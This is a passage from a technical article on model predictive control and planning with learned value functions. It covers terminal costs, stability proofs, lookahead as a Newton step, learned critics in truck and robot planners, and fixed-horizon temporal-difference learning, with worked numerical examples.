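| N = 2, no terminal cost | 1.82 | 395 |
| N = 3, no terminal cost | 1.37 | 23 |
| N = 4, no terminal cost | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| N = 5, no terminal cost | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| Any N, terminal cost 31.3x² | 0.48 | 0.0007 |

At N = 3 the controller does push back, but too weakly, and replanning doesn't help because every new plan has the same defect.

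The last row uses the exact cost of the infinite future. For a linear system with quadratic costs, the optimal total cost has the form Kx², and the Bellman equation reduces to an equation for K, called the Riccati equation. Here it is

K = 40K / (10 + K) + 1

with the positive solution K = 31.3. If the controller adds 31.3x² at the end of its window, it chooses the optimal input, u = −1.52x, whether N is 1 or 100.

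*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) notes two conditions on this result. The terminal cost must use the same discount factor as the rest of the objective, and it can't be exact if it ignores constraints that still apply after the window. The usual obstacle is solving the Bellman equation, which engineers generally can't do over a large region when the state has more than two or three dimensions, according to Krener's *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control and Al'brekht's Method* (2019). Instead, they commonly approximate the system near its target by a linear one, solve the Riccati equation for that, and use the resulting quadratic as the terminal cost. Others learn the terminal cost from data.

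### The standard stability argument

An approximate terminal cost can still guarantee stability. Suppose the controller has found the best N-step plan, with total cost C, and applies its first input. At the next state it could keep the other N − 1 inputs and add one more, chosen by some simple local controller κ. Compared with the old plan, this one

- drops the stage cost of the step just taken,
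- adds the stage cost of the extra step, and
- replaces the terminal cost at the old endpoint with the terminal cost one step later.

Now suppose that, for every state x where a plan may end,

V_f(next state under κ) ≤ V_f(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x))

The terminal cost then falls by at least as much as the extra step adds, so the extended plan's total cost is at most the previous optimal cost minus the stage cost just incurred. The controller optimises again and finds a plan at least as good, so the optimal cost falls at every step by at least the current stage cost. It can't fall below zero, so the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and the state approaches the target.

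In the example, a terminal cost of 40x² passes the test with the local controller u = −1.5x. The state halves, so the terminal cost falls by 30x², which is more than the stage cost of 23.5x². A terminal cost of 25x² fails with every local controller. A terminal cost that passes can't be lower than the true optimal cost, because summing the inequality along κ's path shows that V_f is at least the total stage cost under κ, which is itself at least the optimal cost.

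For nonlinear systems the inequality often holds only near the target, so the standard design adds a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end inside a region where the inequality holds. Krener points out that the size of this region is very hard to work out, and proposes checking during operation instead. The controller extends its predicted path by a few steps under κ and tests whether the terminal cost falls as the inequality requires. If it doesn't, the controller lengthens the horizon.

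### Lookahead as a Newton step

The terminal cost 25x² fails the test, yet a one-step controller using it is stable and nearly optimal. Bertsekas explains this with Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent line at a first guess, solving the easier straight-line problem, and taking the answer as the next guess.

The right-hand side of the Riccati equation, F(K), gives the cost F(K)x² of one optimal step followed by a terminal cost of Kx². At the guess K = 25, F is 29.6 and its slope is 0.33, so the tangent there crosses the line F = K at K = 31.8. Running the one-step controller with terminal cost 25x² forever also costs 31.8x². The two agree because the controller follows a fixed rule u = Lx, and the cost of one step under that rule, including the terminal cost Kx², is a straight line in K that is tangent to F at K = 25.

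Newton's method converges fast near the solution, so moderate errors in the terminal cost leave only small errors in performance:

| Terminal cost, one-step controller | Multiplier per step | Actual long-run cost | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x² | 1.33 | Infinite | Unstable |
| 15x² | 0.80 | 42.8x² | 37% |
| 25x² | 0.57 | 31.8x² | 1.5% |
| 31.3x² | 0.48 | 31.3x² | 0% |
| 50x² | 0.33 | 32.4x² | 3.4% |
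| 100x² | 0.18 | 35.2x² | 12% |

An estimate that is 20% too low worsens performance by 1.5%, and one that is more than three times too high worsens it by 12%. However, the controller is unstable at weights below 10. Overestimating is safer here because F flattens out above the solution.

A longer horizon improves the guess before the Newton step. An N-step search applies F to the terminal weight N − 1 times, then behaves like a one-step controller with the resulting weight. If the terminal weight is zero, the resulting weights are 0, 1, 4.6 and 13.7 for N = 1 to 4. The weight first exceeds 10 at N = 4, the horizon at which the controller without a terminal cost became stable.

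The same interpretation explains why rollout works well. The fixed rule u = −1.2x has a long-run cost of 42.8x². A one-step controller that uses this cost as its terminal cost reduces the total to 31.9x², within 2% of the optimum. The cost of any stable base policy passes the stability test, so rollout with such a policy gives a stable controller at any N.

Bertsekas argues that only the first step of lookahead needs precise optimisation, because it is the Newton step. The later steps improve the starting point for that step and can be simplified. For example, a controller may replace random disturbances after the first step with their typical values. He therefore warns that pruning first moves, as Monte Carlo tree search often does, can seriously harm the result.

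Bertsekas also considers the Newton step more important than the training that produced the terminal cost. In the example, this is true once the weight is safely above 10. With a weight of 5 and one step of lookahead, the controller fails however precisely it optimises, and it needs a better terminal cost or a longer horizon. The Newton-step interpretation extends well beyond linear systems, but it is more complicated for games between two opponents, because their Bellman equation lacks the shape that makes Newton's method well behaved.

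### Stability without a terminal cost

Engineers can leave out the terminal cost if a long enough horizon makes up for its absence, and many do. *Optimization Based Solutions for Control and State Estimation in Non-holonomic Mobile Robots* (2018) observes that controllers without one are easy to implement and often behave well. It adds that terminal costs are typically accurate only near the target, which is why they are usually paired with a terminal constraint.

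A controller can work only from states where some plan satisfies all the constraints, and a terminal constraint that requires the plan to end in a small region rules out many of those states. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) tested a controller for two connected water tanks. Without a terminal constraint, the controller could find a plan at every horizon tested, but when each plan had to end exactly at the target, it could find one only at longer horizons.

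Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, leave out terminal terms for this reason and for another. A terminal cost makes it much harder to calculate how far the controller falls short of the true optimum. Their controller moves goods through a network with limited capacity. Suppose the best cost over any number of steps is never more than γ times the lowest possible stage cost in the current state. Then the controller is stable if

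N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1))

A large γ means that the cost of a disturbance is spread over many steps, so a short window misses most of it. In one example γ is 6.4, which gives N = 12. At N = 16 the formula guarantees a total cost of at most 1.85 times the optimum. In a simulation the controller's cost was 56.5, compared with 112.0 for the simple rule behind the bound.

Schurig and colleagues call the bound conservative. For the doubling system, where γ is 31.3, the formula requires N = 108, although N = 4 is enough. The bound has to cover every system with the same γ, including much less favourable ones. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (Pannek and Worthmann, 2011) is one attempt to narrow this gap between theory and observed behaviour.

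### Four water tanks

A short horizon can also destabilise a system that would settle if left alone. The usual example has four water tanks, whose levels settle when the two pumps feeding them run at a constant rate. Each pump sends part of its flow directly into a lower tank and the rest into an upper tank, which drains into the other lower tank.

*Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (2021) reports that a controller with N = 14, or 42 seconds of prediction, fails to stabilise the tanks unless the designer adds another penalty to the cost. *On the design of terminal ingredients for data-driven MPC* (2021) uses a linear version of the system and a horizon of 15. The controller was stable with a terminal cost but not when that cost was set to zero. Requiring the plan to end exactly at the target failed from one starting state, because no such plan existed at any horizon up to 24. In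 *Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (2019), errors grew even with a horizon of 30 unless the controller had a terminal constraint or a larger penalty on pumping. These studies use different models and costs, so they don't establish a single critical horizon.

The way the tanks are connected suggests why a short horizon does harm. Water pumped into an upper tank affects a lower one only after a delay, and in a common version of the problem, the stage cost gives the upper levels a hundredth of the weight of the lower ones. A controller with a short horizon can therefore correct the lower tanks now while leaving the upper ones at levels that cause problems later, adding almost nothing to the predicted cost.

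In *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, Köhler and Allgöwer (2021) calculated the prediction horizon that the theory requires for this system if the controller has no terminal terms. A simple bound requires more than 600 steps, or half an hour of prediction. A refined method still requires 132 steps, even with a heavy extra weight in the cost and with the controller applying 20 inputs before it plans again.

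### Adding a finite tail

Köhler and Allgöwer's own design lies between the two approaches. The controller optimises N steps, then simulates M more under a known stabilising rule and adds up their costs. This truncated rollout needs neither a terminal constraint nor a formula for the remaining cost.

For the four tanks, N = 5 and M = 25 guarantee stability over a reasonable range of starting states. The value horizon is 30 steps, or 90 seconds, but the controller chooses inputs for only five of those steps. Near the target, even N = 1 and M = 8 gave a stable system. In the doubling example, a five-step tail under u = −1.2x is equivalent to a terminal cost of 38.2x², and a one-step controller that uses it has a cost 0.8% above the optimum.

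A longer tail improves stability, but it can't make performance optimal, because the rule that controls the tail isn't optimal. The controller has to plan more steps itself to reach the optimum.

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that doesn't need a known rule. It optimises all N + M steps but multiplies the costs of the last M by a weight λ of at least 1, to stand in for the costs beyond the window. Suppose the M-step optimal cost, used alone, falls at each step by only a fraction α of the stage cost. Multiplying it by λ = 1/α makes it fall by the full stage cost, as the standard argument requires.

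A larger λ extends the stability guarantee to more starting states, up to nearly all those from which the system can reach a small region around the target in N steps. But it weakens the performance guarantee, which limits the total cost to λ times the optimum. In a test with N = 10 and M = 6, α was 0.76, so the smallest permitted λ was 1.31, which limits the cost to at most 31% above the optimum. At the largest λ tested, 10,000, the controller is provably stable from many more states, but the cost limit is too loose to be useful.

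### When a terminal cost of zero is enough

With discounting, costs beyond the horizon may carry so little weight that a zero terminal cost does no harm. In *Data-Driven MPC with Adaptively Sampled Non-Expert Demonstrations*, Pan, Castellano and Mallada (2026) simulate a rocket that has to land upright and at rest. They use a discount factor of 0.8, which gives a time scale of five steps, and test horizons N from 15 to 27. A cost just beyond the horizon has a weight of 0.035 at N = 15 and 0.002 at N = 27.

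Small weights aren't enough, because a controller that ignores the future might steer into a state where later costs are very large. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that the true remaining cost at the end of a plan is at most C times the optimal cost at its start, and that the first stage cost is at least a fraction v of the planned total. In their simulations, C was about 2.06 and v about 0.23. With these values, their inequality implies that the controller's total cost is at most 54% above the optimum at N = 15 and about 2% above it at N = 27.

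In tests on 50 landings, a fast policy built from the controller's stored solutions had errors far below the guaranteed limit. The errors were similar at all the horizons, which suggests that 15 steps were already enough. The planner has a short value horizon, but the discount factor makes the task's own horizon short too.

### The cost of short sight in an energy system

When the aim is stability, a suboptimal controller may be acceptable. As Krener remarks, engineers choose the stage cost themselves as a means of steering the system to its target. In economic MPC, the stage cost represents real money, and a stable controller can still waste a lot of it.

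Msaad and McAllister (2026), in *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients*, simulated a site that must meet a constant demand for electricity over 24 days while the price varies. The site can buy from the grid or draw on two batteries. The small battery is 99% efficient at both charging and discharging. The large one is 95% efficient at each but holds 14 times as much. Every controller makes a decision once per half-hour.

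The standard MPC controller minimises the cost of electricity over the next 48 steps, or one day. Msaad and McAllister specify no terminal cost or terminal constraint for it, so it assigns no value to energy left in a battery at the end of the window. The small battery wastes less energy than the large one and can meet the full demand for about 30 hours, which is longer than the window. Using the large battery therefore has little benefit within a single day, and the controller almost never charged it, although it could cover more than two weeks of demand with energy bought when prices are low.

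The usual remedy, a terminal cost built around a steady state, wouldn't work here, because holding the batteries at a constant level defeats their purpose. Msaad and McAllister start instead from a crude rule that charges the large battery whenever the price is below a threshold and uses it whenever the price is above. At each step, their policy-guided controller simulates one further step under the rule from the end of its previous plan. The new plan must end within a set distance of the resulting state, and the terminal cost is proportional to how far from that state the plan ends.

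| Controller | Total cost | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal plan for all 24 days | 50,527 | 0% |
| Policy-guided MPC, one-day window | 53,245 | 5.4% |
| Price rule alone | 70,532 | 39.6% |
| Standard MPC, one-day window | 78,104 | 54.6% |

The standard controller did worse than the crude rule, although it optimised every decision within its window. The policy-guided controller used the same window and removed about 90% of the standard controller's excess cost. Its terminal cost steers the plan towards battery levels that the rule would reach, rather than forecasting future spending. The rule's price threshold reflects the fact that cheap energy is worth storing for longer than a day.

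That threshold also contains information about prices that the standard controller didn't have. The policy-guided version added both a terminal cost and a terminal constraint, and Msaad and McAllister didn't test them separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from each. It does show that the one-day window did not itself prevent near-optimal control.

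## Learned value functions in robot and vehicle planners

Most of the terminal costs described so far came from solving an equation near a target or simulating a simple rule forward. Both methods are hard to apply to a robot arm in a cluttered space or a truck in traffic, which is why many robot planners learn their leaf values from experience. Learned values are never exact, so it matters how much their errors can worsen the plan and how much extra search can reduce that effect.

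### What an error in the leaf value can cost

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* gives a bound on the loss. Let H be the search depth and e the largest error of the leaf value in any state. If the model is exact and the planner always finds the plan with the highest score, its return falls short of the optimum by at most

2γ^H e / (1 − γ^H)

In the worst case, the leaf value is e too low at the end of the best plan and e too high at the end of a worse one. Leaf values are discounted by γ^H, so the planner may choose a plan that is worse by up to 2γ^H e. After carrying out the H steps, it plans again and can make the same error, with the loss discounted by a further γ^H. The bound is the sum of these losses.

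If every leaf value is set to zero, e equals the largest true value. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, true values can reach 100. The table compares zero leaf values (e = 100) with a critic whose error is at most 5% of that maximum (e = 5).

| Search depth H | Bound as a multiple of e | Zero leaf value | Critic with 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 19,800 | 990 |
| 5 | 38.8 | 3,881 | 194 |
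| 20 | 8.98 | 898 | 45 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 115 | 5.8 |

The loss can't exceed 100 here, so entries above 100 guarantee nothing. The table's bounds for zero leaf values are also looser than they need to be. Adding the same constant to every leaf doesn't change which plan scores highest, so a leaf value of 50 everywhere leads to the same choices as zero, and its largest error is only 50. Using that error halves the third column, but the bound still falls below 100 only from a depth of 69, compared with 10 for the critic.

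There is a catch, because the proof assumes that the planner carries out all H steps before planning again. Most robot planners replan after every action. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2020), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, define the lookahead choice in a way that covers this case. Like Bertsekas, they treat it as a one-step search whose leaf values come from a search of H − 1 steps. Those leaf values have an error of at most γ^(H−1) e, and the standard one-step bound then gives

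2γ^H e / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this bound is 198e at a depth of 1, 190e at 5 and 164e at 20. Depth helps much less than in the first bound because an error at a different leaf could affect each new plan. Halving the critic's error halves the bound, as does searching 69 steps deeper. Both bounds are worst cases, and replanning usually helps in practice because it corrects for errors in the model.

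### Dividing the work between the model and the critic

The full bound in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* also covers an inexact model and an imperfect search for plans:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H e]

Here ε_p is the amount by which the chosen plan can fall short of the best one under the model. C is the cost of model error:

C = ε_m × [R (γ + 2γ² + … + (H − 1)γ^(H−1)) + H γ^H V_max]

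R is the largest reward, V_max is the largest leaf value, and ε_m is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. After t simulated steps, the simulation has gone wrong with probability at most tε_m, so later rewards are less reliable and the leaf value is the least reliable.

The paper presents this as a trade-off in which a longer search relies more on the model and less on the critic. In the formula, however, the model's contribution to the bound is the same at every depth if V_max is R/(1 − γ), the highest value possible. It simplifies to 2γRε_m/(1 − γ)², which is 19.8 when γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε_m = 0.001. With the critic that has 5% error, this is 2% of the total bound at a depth of 1, 31% at 20 and 77% at 100. On these assumptions, searching deeper increases the model's share of the bound but never increases the bound itself.

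In real models, the error per step tends to grow as the simulation goes on, as it did in MuZero's Atari models.

Adding a search to an existing critic can noticeably improve performance. The paper's experiments compared the policy trained with each critic against a planner that used the same critic for its leaf values. The critics were trained on fixed datasets of simulated robot movement. The planner scored 16% higher on average with one training method and 29% higher with the other. The gain was 76% in one test with a one-legged hopping robot but at most 1.3% in the listed tests with a simulated cheetah.

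They also tested a planner with the same search depth but no critic to supply leaf values, and it did poorly on walking and manipulation tasks. On a simulated radio-controlled car rewarded for circling at a set speed, only the planners with a critic learned to drift. Another version, whose critic predicted the returns of the program's past behaviour instead of the best achievable returns, also did poorly, although its leaf values accounted for rewards beyond the search depth.

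### A truck in highway traffic

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* compares several leaf values in one planner. A simulated 12-metre truck drives on a three-lane highway among vehicles that react to it. Every 0.2 seconds, the planner searches one to five steps ahead to choose an acceleration and decide whether to change lanes. The cost function penalises unsafe gaps and deviations from 25 metres per second, and it penalises collisions very heavily.

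Each leaf value is zero, the result of a 10- or 20-step rollout under a simple driving rule, or the output of a critic. The critic learned by bootstrapping from the same costs, with a discount factor of 0.98. This gives it a time scale of 50 steps, or 10 seconds, while the longest search covers one second. The truck's measurements of other vehicles were noisy. Each entry below gives the share of 100 episodes that ended in a collision, followed by the average cost per step.

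| Search depth | Zero | Rollout, 10 steps | Rollout, 20 steps | Learned critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86%; 234,519 | 39%; 65,159 | 43%; 65,150 | 0%; 1,475 |
| 2 | 0%; 1,769 | 0%; 1,072 | 3%; 5,851 | 0%; 585 |
| 3 | 0%; 830 | 1%; 3,261 | 4%; 6,395 | 0%; 329 |
| 4 | 0%; 1,259 | 2%; 3,978 | 4%; 5,129 | 0%; 979 |
| 5 | 0%; 754 | 1%; 2,499 | 2%; 2,390 | 1%; 1,872 |

With zero leaf values and one step of search, the truck holds its speed until it hits something, because the benefit of braking comes after that step. The critic penalizes being close behind a slow vehicle, which prevented every collision at the same depth. A second step of search without the critic also prevented every collision, so for avoiding collisions the critic replaced only 0.2 seconds of simulation.

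The critic also lowered the average cost, but this result is less certain. Its best average was 329, at a depth of 3, compared with 754 for zero leaf values at a depth of 5, but costs varied so much between episodes that the difference is less than twice its standard error. One collision in 100 episodes adds about 670 to the average. When the experimenters removed the measurement noise, the critic's planner had a collision at depth 3 and its cost rose to 1,015, while its cost at depth 2 was 257. The critic clearly helps at depths of 1 and 2, but the experiment doesn't establish which depth is best.

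Extending the rollout from two seconds to four made the results worse at most depths. The rollout assumes that the surrounding vehicles stay in their lanes, so it predicts safe gaps that may not exist, and a longer value horizon did not help when the prediction was wrong.

The critic's horizon also had to be chosen carefully. With a discount factor of 0.995, the program learned to avoid collisions by slowing almost to a standstill. At 0.90 and 0.95, no trained version survived a 500-episode test. The critic's units also have to match the planner's. When the experimenters trained critics with a heavier penalty on speed errors than the planner used, the critics' own driving policies trained stably, but the combined planner got worse.

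### A robot arm in a maze

*TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a robot arm that is allowed to touch obstacles anywhere along its length. In one task, the arm must move between posts, often by sliding against them. The planner simulates 100 action sequences for eight steps each, or 0.2 seconds.

One robot arm's planner used a critic that learned from recorded demonstrations with a discount factor of 0.99. At the recording rate of 40 steps per second, this gives a time scale of 2.5 seconds, more than ten times the length of the search. The arm reached its goal in 6 of 10 trials with the critic and in 2 of 10 without it.

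Ten trials per version is a small sample. If the critic made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 17% of the time. The version without a critic still has some information about the goal, because the cost at every simulated step includes a measure of how far the predicted state is from the goal. That measure can be misleading in a maze, where the arm may have to move away from the goal to get around a post. The result fits the other experiments but would be weak evidence by itself.

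### How planners find a critic's mistakes

Robot planners compare many plans, so they are prone to the failure seen in MuZero's breadth-first search, where the highest score tends to be an overestimate. A more thorough search makes the overestimate larger. If all plans are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a typical size of 1, the best-looking of 10 plans is overestimated by about 1.5 on average, the best of 100 by 2.5 and the best of 1,000 by 3.2.

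Bejjani and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2018, in their work on pushing objects through clutter. They trained a critic on example plans, which contain no information about the actions that the example planner rejected. The critic still gives those actions values, which may be higher than the value of the chosen action. When this happened, they lowered the rejected action's training target to the value of a state k steps further from the goal than the chosen action. For example, if the chosen action is 10 steps from the goal and each step has a reward of −1, its value is −10 without discounting. With k = 3, a rejected action that the critic values above −10 gets a training target of −13.

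*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) analyses planners that use rewards learned from human preferences, but its argument applies to any error in a plan's score, including one from a critic. An error that all candidate plans share does not affect the choice. The harm depends on the spread σ of the errors across plans and on how strongly the planner concentrates on a few plans. If it puts all its weight on one of 100 plans, it can overestimate its improvement over a random choice by up to 9.9σ. If it spreads its weight evenly over the ten best, the limit is 3σ. If σ is as large as the spread of the learned scores, no amount of search guarantees any improvement.

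### Attempts to limit the damage

Researchers have tested several remedies on TD-MPC2 and its relatives. These programs learn a critic, a policy network called the actor, and a model of a simulated robot. The planner samples sequences of actions, some proposed by the actor, and repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the sequences with the highest total of simulated rewards and leaf value.

One remedy is to reduce the mismatch between the planner and the actor, the policy that the critic evaluates. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* calls this mismatch "actor divergence" and reduces it by keeping the planner's actions close to the actor's. Without this restriction, a simulated two-legged walker learned poorly. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) instead restricts the actor, so that the critic evaluates fewer actions that are missing from the data. It compares TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average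 return from 100 episodes and finds that the estimates remain too high. TD-MPC2 still performs well on some tasks, which is less surprising if much of the overestimate is common to all the plans it compares.

Critics can also underestimate the value of some states. The planner then avoids those states, so it is less likely to discover the error. Random sampling partly corrected this in TD-MPC2, but *Dream-MPC* warns that planners tend to get stuck near their starting point when they improve a plan by following the gradient of its score.

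Another approach is to train several critics and average their estimates. If their errors are independent, averaging four critics halves the typical error. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) tests this on four tasks by planning from 512 stored states and then carrying out the same three actions in the simulator. Averaging over the critics and models made the planner less able to exploit an error in any one of them. However, this test uses the learned critics to estimate the return after the three actions, so it can't detect errors that all of them share.

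Disagreement between critics can also be a sign that a value estimate may be unreliable. *EfficientTDMPC* penalises uncertain plans when it revisits stored states to produce new training targets. Also applying the penalty while the robot was acting brought no further improvement on four humanoid tasks, possibly because acting on an overvalued plan produces the data needed to correct the critic. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) builds the penalty into the planner by lowering the leaf value where the critics disagree. It also uses the returns of finished episodes to decide how closely the actor should imitate each of the planner's past actions.

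*Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) describes a controller that has four value estimates and uses the variation among them to set the critic's weight relative to the ordinary cost. With an incomplete and biased model, the ordinary controller let a pendulum tip over. The combined controller approached its target more slowly and kept the pendulum's motion within bounds. These were example runs from different starting states, so they don't give a success rate.

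*GP--RL--MPC* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns an uncertainty with each estimate, and adjusts the terminal cost for that uncertainty. To allow for random disturbances at the leaf, it pairs each predicted state during training with the return from the state that the robot reached after a disturbance, so the estimate averages over the disturbances' effects. The uncertainty reflects gaps in the critic's training data and doesn't directly measure how far the simulator differs from the real machine.

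### Searching deeper where the critic is weak

A fixed search depth wastes computation in states where the critic is accurate and may be too short in states where it is poor. Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues (2022), in *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead*, vary the depth from state to state. In their example of a robot reaching for an object, a few steps of search add little while the object is far away, but the robot has to plan precisely when it is close.

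The method applies to training in rounds, where each round evaluates the current policy and then improves it by search. For example, in a chain of 1,000 states with two actions in each and a reward only at the end, the reward's influence moves back one state per round with a one-step search and eight with an eight-step search. But the deeper search makes a difference only in the few states that this influence is about to reach. Searching eight steps everywhere takes about 256,000 simulated sequences per round, while searching deeply only in those states takes about 2,500 and progresses just as fast.

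To find these states, the program first searches one step ahead from every state, then searches further from those whose value is still far from optimal. One version searches further wherever this distance exceeds a fixed threshold, and another does so for a fixed share of states. Both need an estimate of the optimal value, which the program is trying to learn. A rough estimate can be enough, especially for the second version, which only needs to rank the states correctly.

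Rosenberg and colleagues tested the method in a 30 × 30 maze. In about 90% of states, a one-step search brought the value much closer to the optimum than the theory guarantees. At every setting, the threshold version needed about as many simulator calls as the best fixed depth. The other version needed clearly fewer at some settings, and it still matched the best fixed depth when its estimate of the optimal value came from a coarser maze, made by merging squares of up to 5 × 5 cells.

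In Atari games, an agent trained without search served as the substitute for the optimal value. The adaptive program learned faster than programs with any fixed search depth from 0 to 3 in Video Pinball and Tutankham, and about as fast as the one with the best fixed depth in Solaris and Berzerk. It needed a separate critic output for each search depth because training failed to converge when all depths shared one.

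All these tests used an exact simulator, which most robots don't have. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that with a learned model, the chosen depth could show how much to trust the critic and the model. This may be difficult when both were trained on the same data, since both could be least reliable in the same states.

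## Value functions that stop at a fixed number of steps

A fixed-horizon value function counts only the next h rewards, unlike the discounted critics in most of these planners. De Asis and colleagues worked out how to train one. They wanted to make training stable. Ignoring later rewards was a side effect, and they had to test whether it did harm.

### Learning each horizon from the one below it

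The h-step return is the sum of the next h rewards:

G_h = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(h−1) r_h

The sum stops early if the task ends before h steps. Because the sum is finite, γ can be 1 even in a task that never ends. The h-step value V_h(s) is the average h-step return from state s under a given policy, and V_0 is zero everywhere.

When the learner leaves state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, it updates its estimates for every horizon h from 1 to a chosen maximum H:

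V_h(s) ← V_h(s) + α [ r + γ V_(h−1)(s′) − V_h(s) ]

Here α is the step size. The target is one observed reward plus an estimate of the h − 1 rewards after it. Ordinary bootstrapping has the same form but uses a single value function on both sides.

Take a chain of four states, A, B, C and D, which the learner passes through in order before the task ends. Leaving A pays 1, leaving B pays nothing, leaving C pays 2 and leaving D pays 10. With γ = 1, the correct values are:

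| Horizon | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Each entry is the state's own reward plus the entry one row up and one column to the right. For example, V_4(A) = 1 + V_3(B) = 13. V_3(A) is only 3 because the reward of 10 comes fourth, counting from A. If every update sets the entry to its target, the first pass through the chain makes the first row correct, the second pass makes the second row correct, and so on.

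### Why the estimates settle

Ordinary bootstrapping can fail badly when the learner also uses a formula or network that ties the values of different states together, and its data come from a different policy from the one it evaluates. Researchers call the combination of these two conditions with bootstrapping the deadly triad.

This problem can arise with only two states. Suppose state X leads to state Y, there are no rewards, and the critic has a single weight w, estimating the value of X as w and the value of Y as 2w. The correct weight is 0. If w starts at 1 and γ is 0.99, the target for X is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Moving a tenth of the way towards it raises w to 1.098, but this also raises the estimate for Y, so the next target is 2.17. If the data contain only steps from X to Y, w passes 11,000 after 100 updates, because there are no data from Y to bring it back down.

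A fixed-horizon critic with a separate weight for each horizon avoids this because no estimate is used to compute its own target. The target for w₁ is zero, since V_0 is zero, so w₁ shrinks by a tenth with each update. The target for w₂ is 1.98w₁, so w₂ also tends to zero, as do w₃ and every later weight. De Asis and colleagues show that with linear formulas and any number of weights, each horizon's update pulls towards its current target, whichever policy supplied the data.

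One test of fixed-horizon value functions used Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem known for making ordinary bootstrapping diverge. All rewards are zero, so every true value is zero. The critic predicted up to 100 steps ahead, and in 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps it consistently converged to the right values. The estimates grew at first because all the horizons started with the same weights, so their early updates matched those of ordinary bootstrapping.

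De Asis and colleagues also prove convergence for the harder case in which the learner improves its policy while learning, but the proof assumes that value estimates for shorter horizons are closer to their final values than those for longer horizons. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence without that condition for a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state and action. This proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every state and gradually shrinks its step size.

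Estimates that settle can still be wrong. In the two-state example, suppose faulty data leave w₁ at 0.01 instead of 0. Then w₂ settles near 0.02, w₁₀ near 4.7 and w₂₀ above 4,000. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general. Even when d features can express the true value of every policy exactly, and the data cover the features as evenly as possible, there are problems in which estimating a policy's value over H steps to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of (d/2)^H samples. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 10^14. The growth can be avoided with data close to what the policy itself would produce, or with features that satisfy stronger conditions. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) describes the same growth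 for discounted values, so it isn't limited to fixed horizons.

With a separate table entry for each state, the requirement is much milder. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *A Sharp Finite-Iteration Theory for Asynchronous Categorical Distributional Temporal-Difference Learning*, study critics that learn the whole distribution of the h-step return. For small errors, the number of observed steps these critics need grows as the cube of the horizon H, so doubling H takes about eight times as much data. In the discounted version, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H in the same formula, and no other method can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

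Other researchers keep the unlimited horizon and try to control the errors directly. The best policy must do at least as well, on average, as any recorded sequence of actions, so *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) adds a penalty whenever the critic's estimates violate this rule.

### What it costs to learn every horizon

A critic with a maximum horizon of 100 makes 100 updates per step instead of one. Richard Sutton described the basic procedure in 1988 but left it untested because of the extra computation. The updates don't depend on one another, so a computer can run them in parallel. A neural network can also share its hidden layers among all the horizons and add only one output for each.

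Skipping horizons also saves work. If each target contains n observed rewards, the critic needs only the horizons n, 2n, 3n and so on up to H, and the number of operations per step is

n − 1 + H/n

For H = 100, this is 100 when n is 1 and 19 when n is 10, the cheapest choice.

The saving is harder to get when the learner also chooses its actions. The best action for the next three steps may differ from the best action for the next thirty, so each horizon has its own best policy. The learner needs that policy at every horizon, including the ones it would otherwise skip. De Asis and colleagues calculated the best actions in 1,000 random 8 × 8 grids and found that most of the disagreement with the 64-step policy was at the shortest horizons. They suggest learning the first few horizons one at a time and skipping after that.

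### Tests of control with a short horizon

De Asis and colleagues used a fixed-horizon form of Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action, assuming that the agent takes the best available action at every later step. Their agents do no search and simply take the action with the highest H-step value, apart from occasional random exploration.

One test used a slippery maze, in which a random move replaces the agent's choice 75% of the time. Each step adds a penalty of 1. The shortest route to the exit takes 14 moves, but with the slipping, the best policy needs about 62 on average. The experimenters tried final horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 48, with 100 runs each.

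The agent with H = 8 performed poorly because its values count only the next eight steps. Any state eight or more moves from the exit is worth −8 whatever the agent does, since no route reaches the exit in fewer than eight steps. The agent starts 14 moves away, so its values are the same for every first move.

A horizon of H = 16 steps did considerably better than 32 or 48, although 16 steps are only about a quarter of a typical successful run. Moving closer to the exit improves the chance of finishing within the window, which is enough to guide the agent. Longer horizons add rewards that depend mostly on random slips, which makes the estimates noisier. Each score is the average length of 100 episodes, so the scores probably favour values that an agent can learn quickly. The longer horizons might have caught up with more training.

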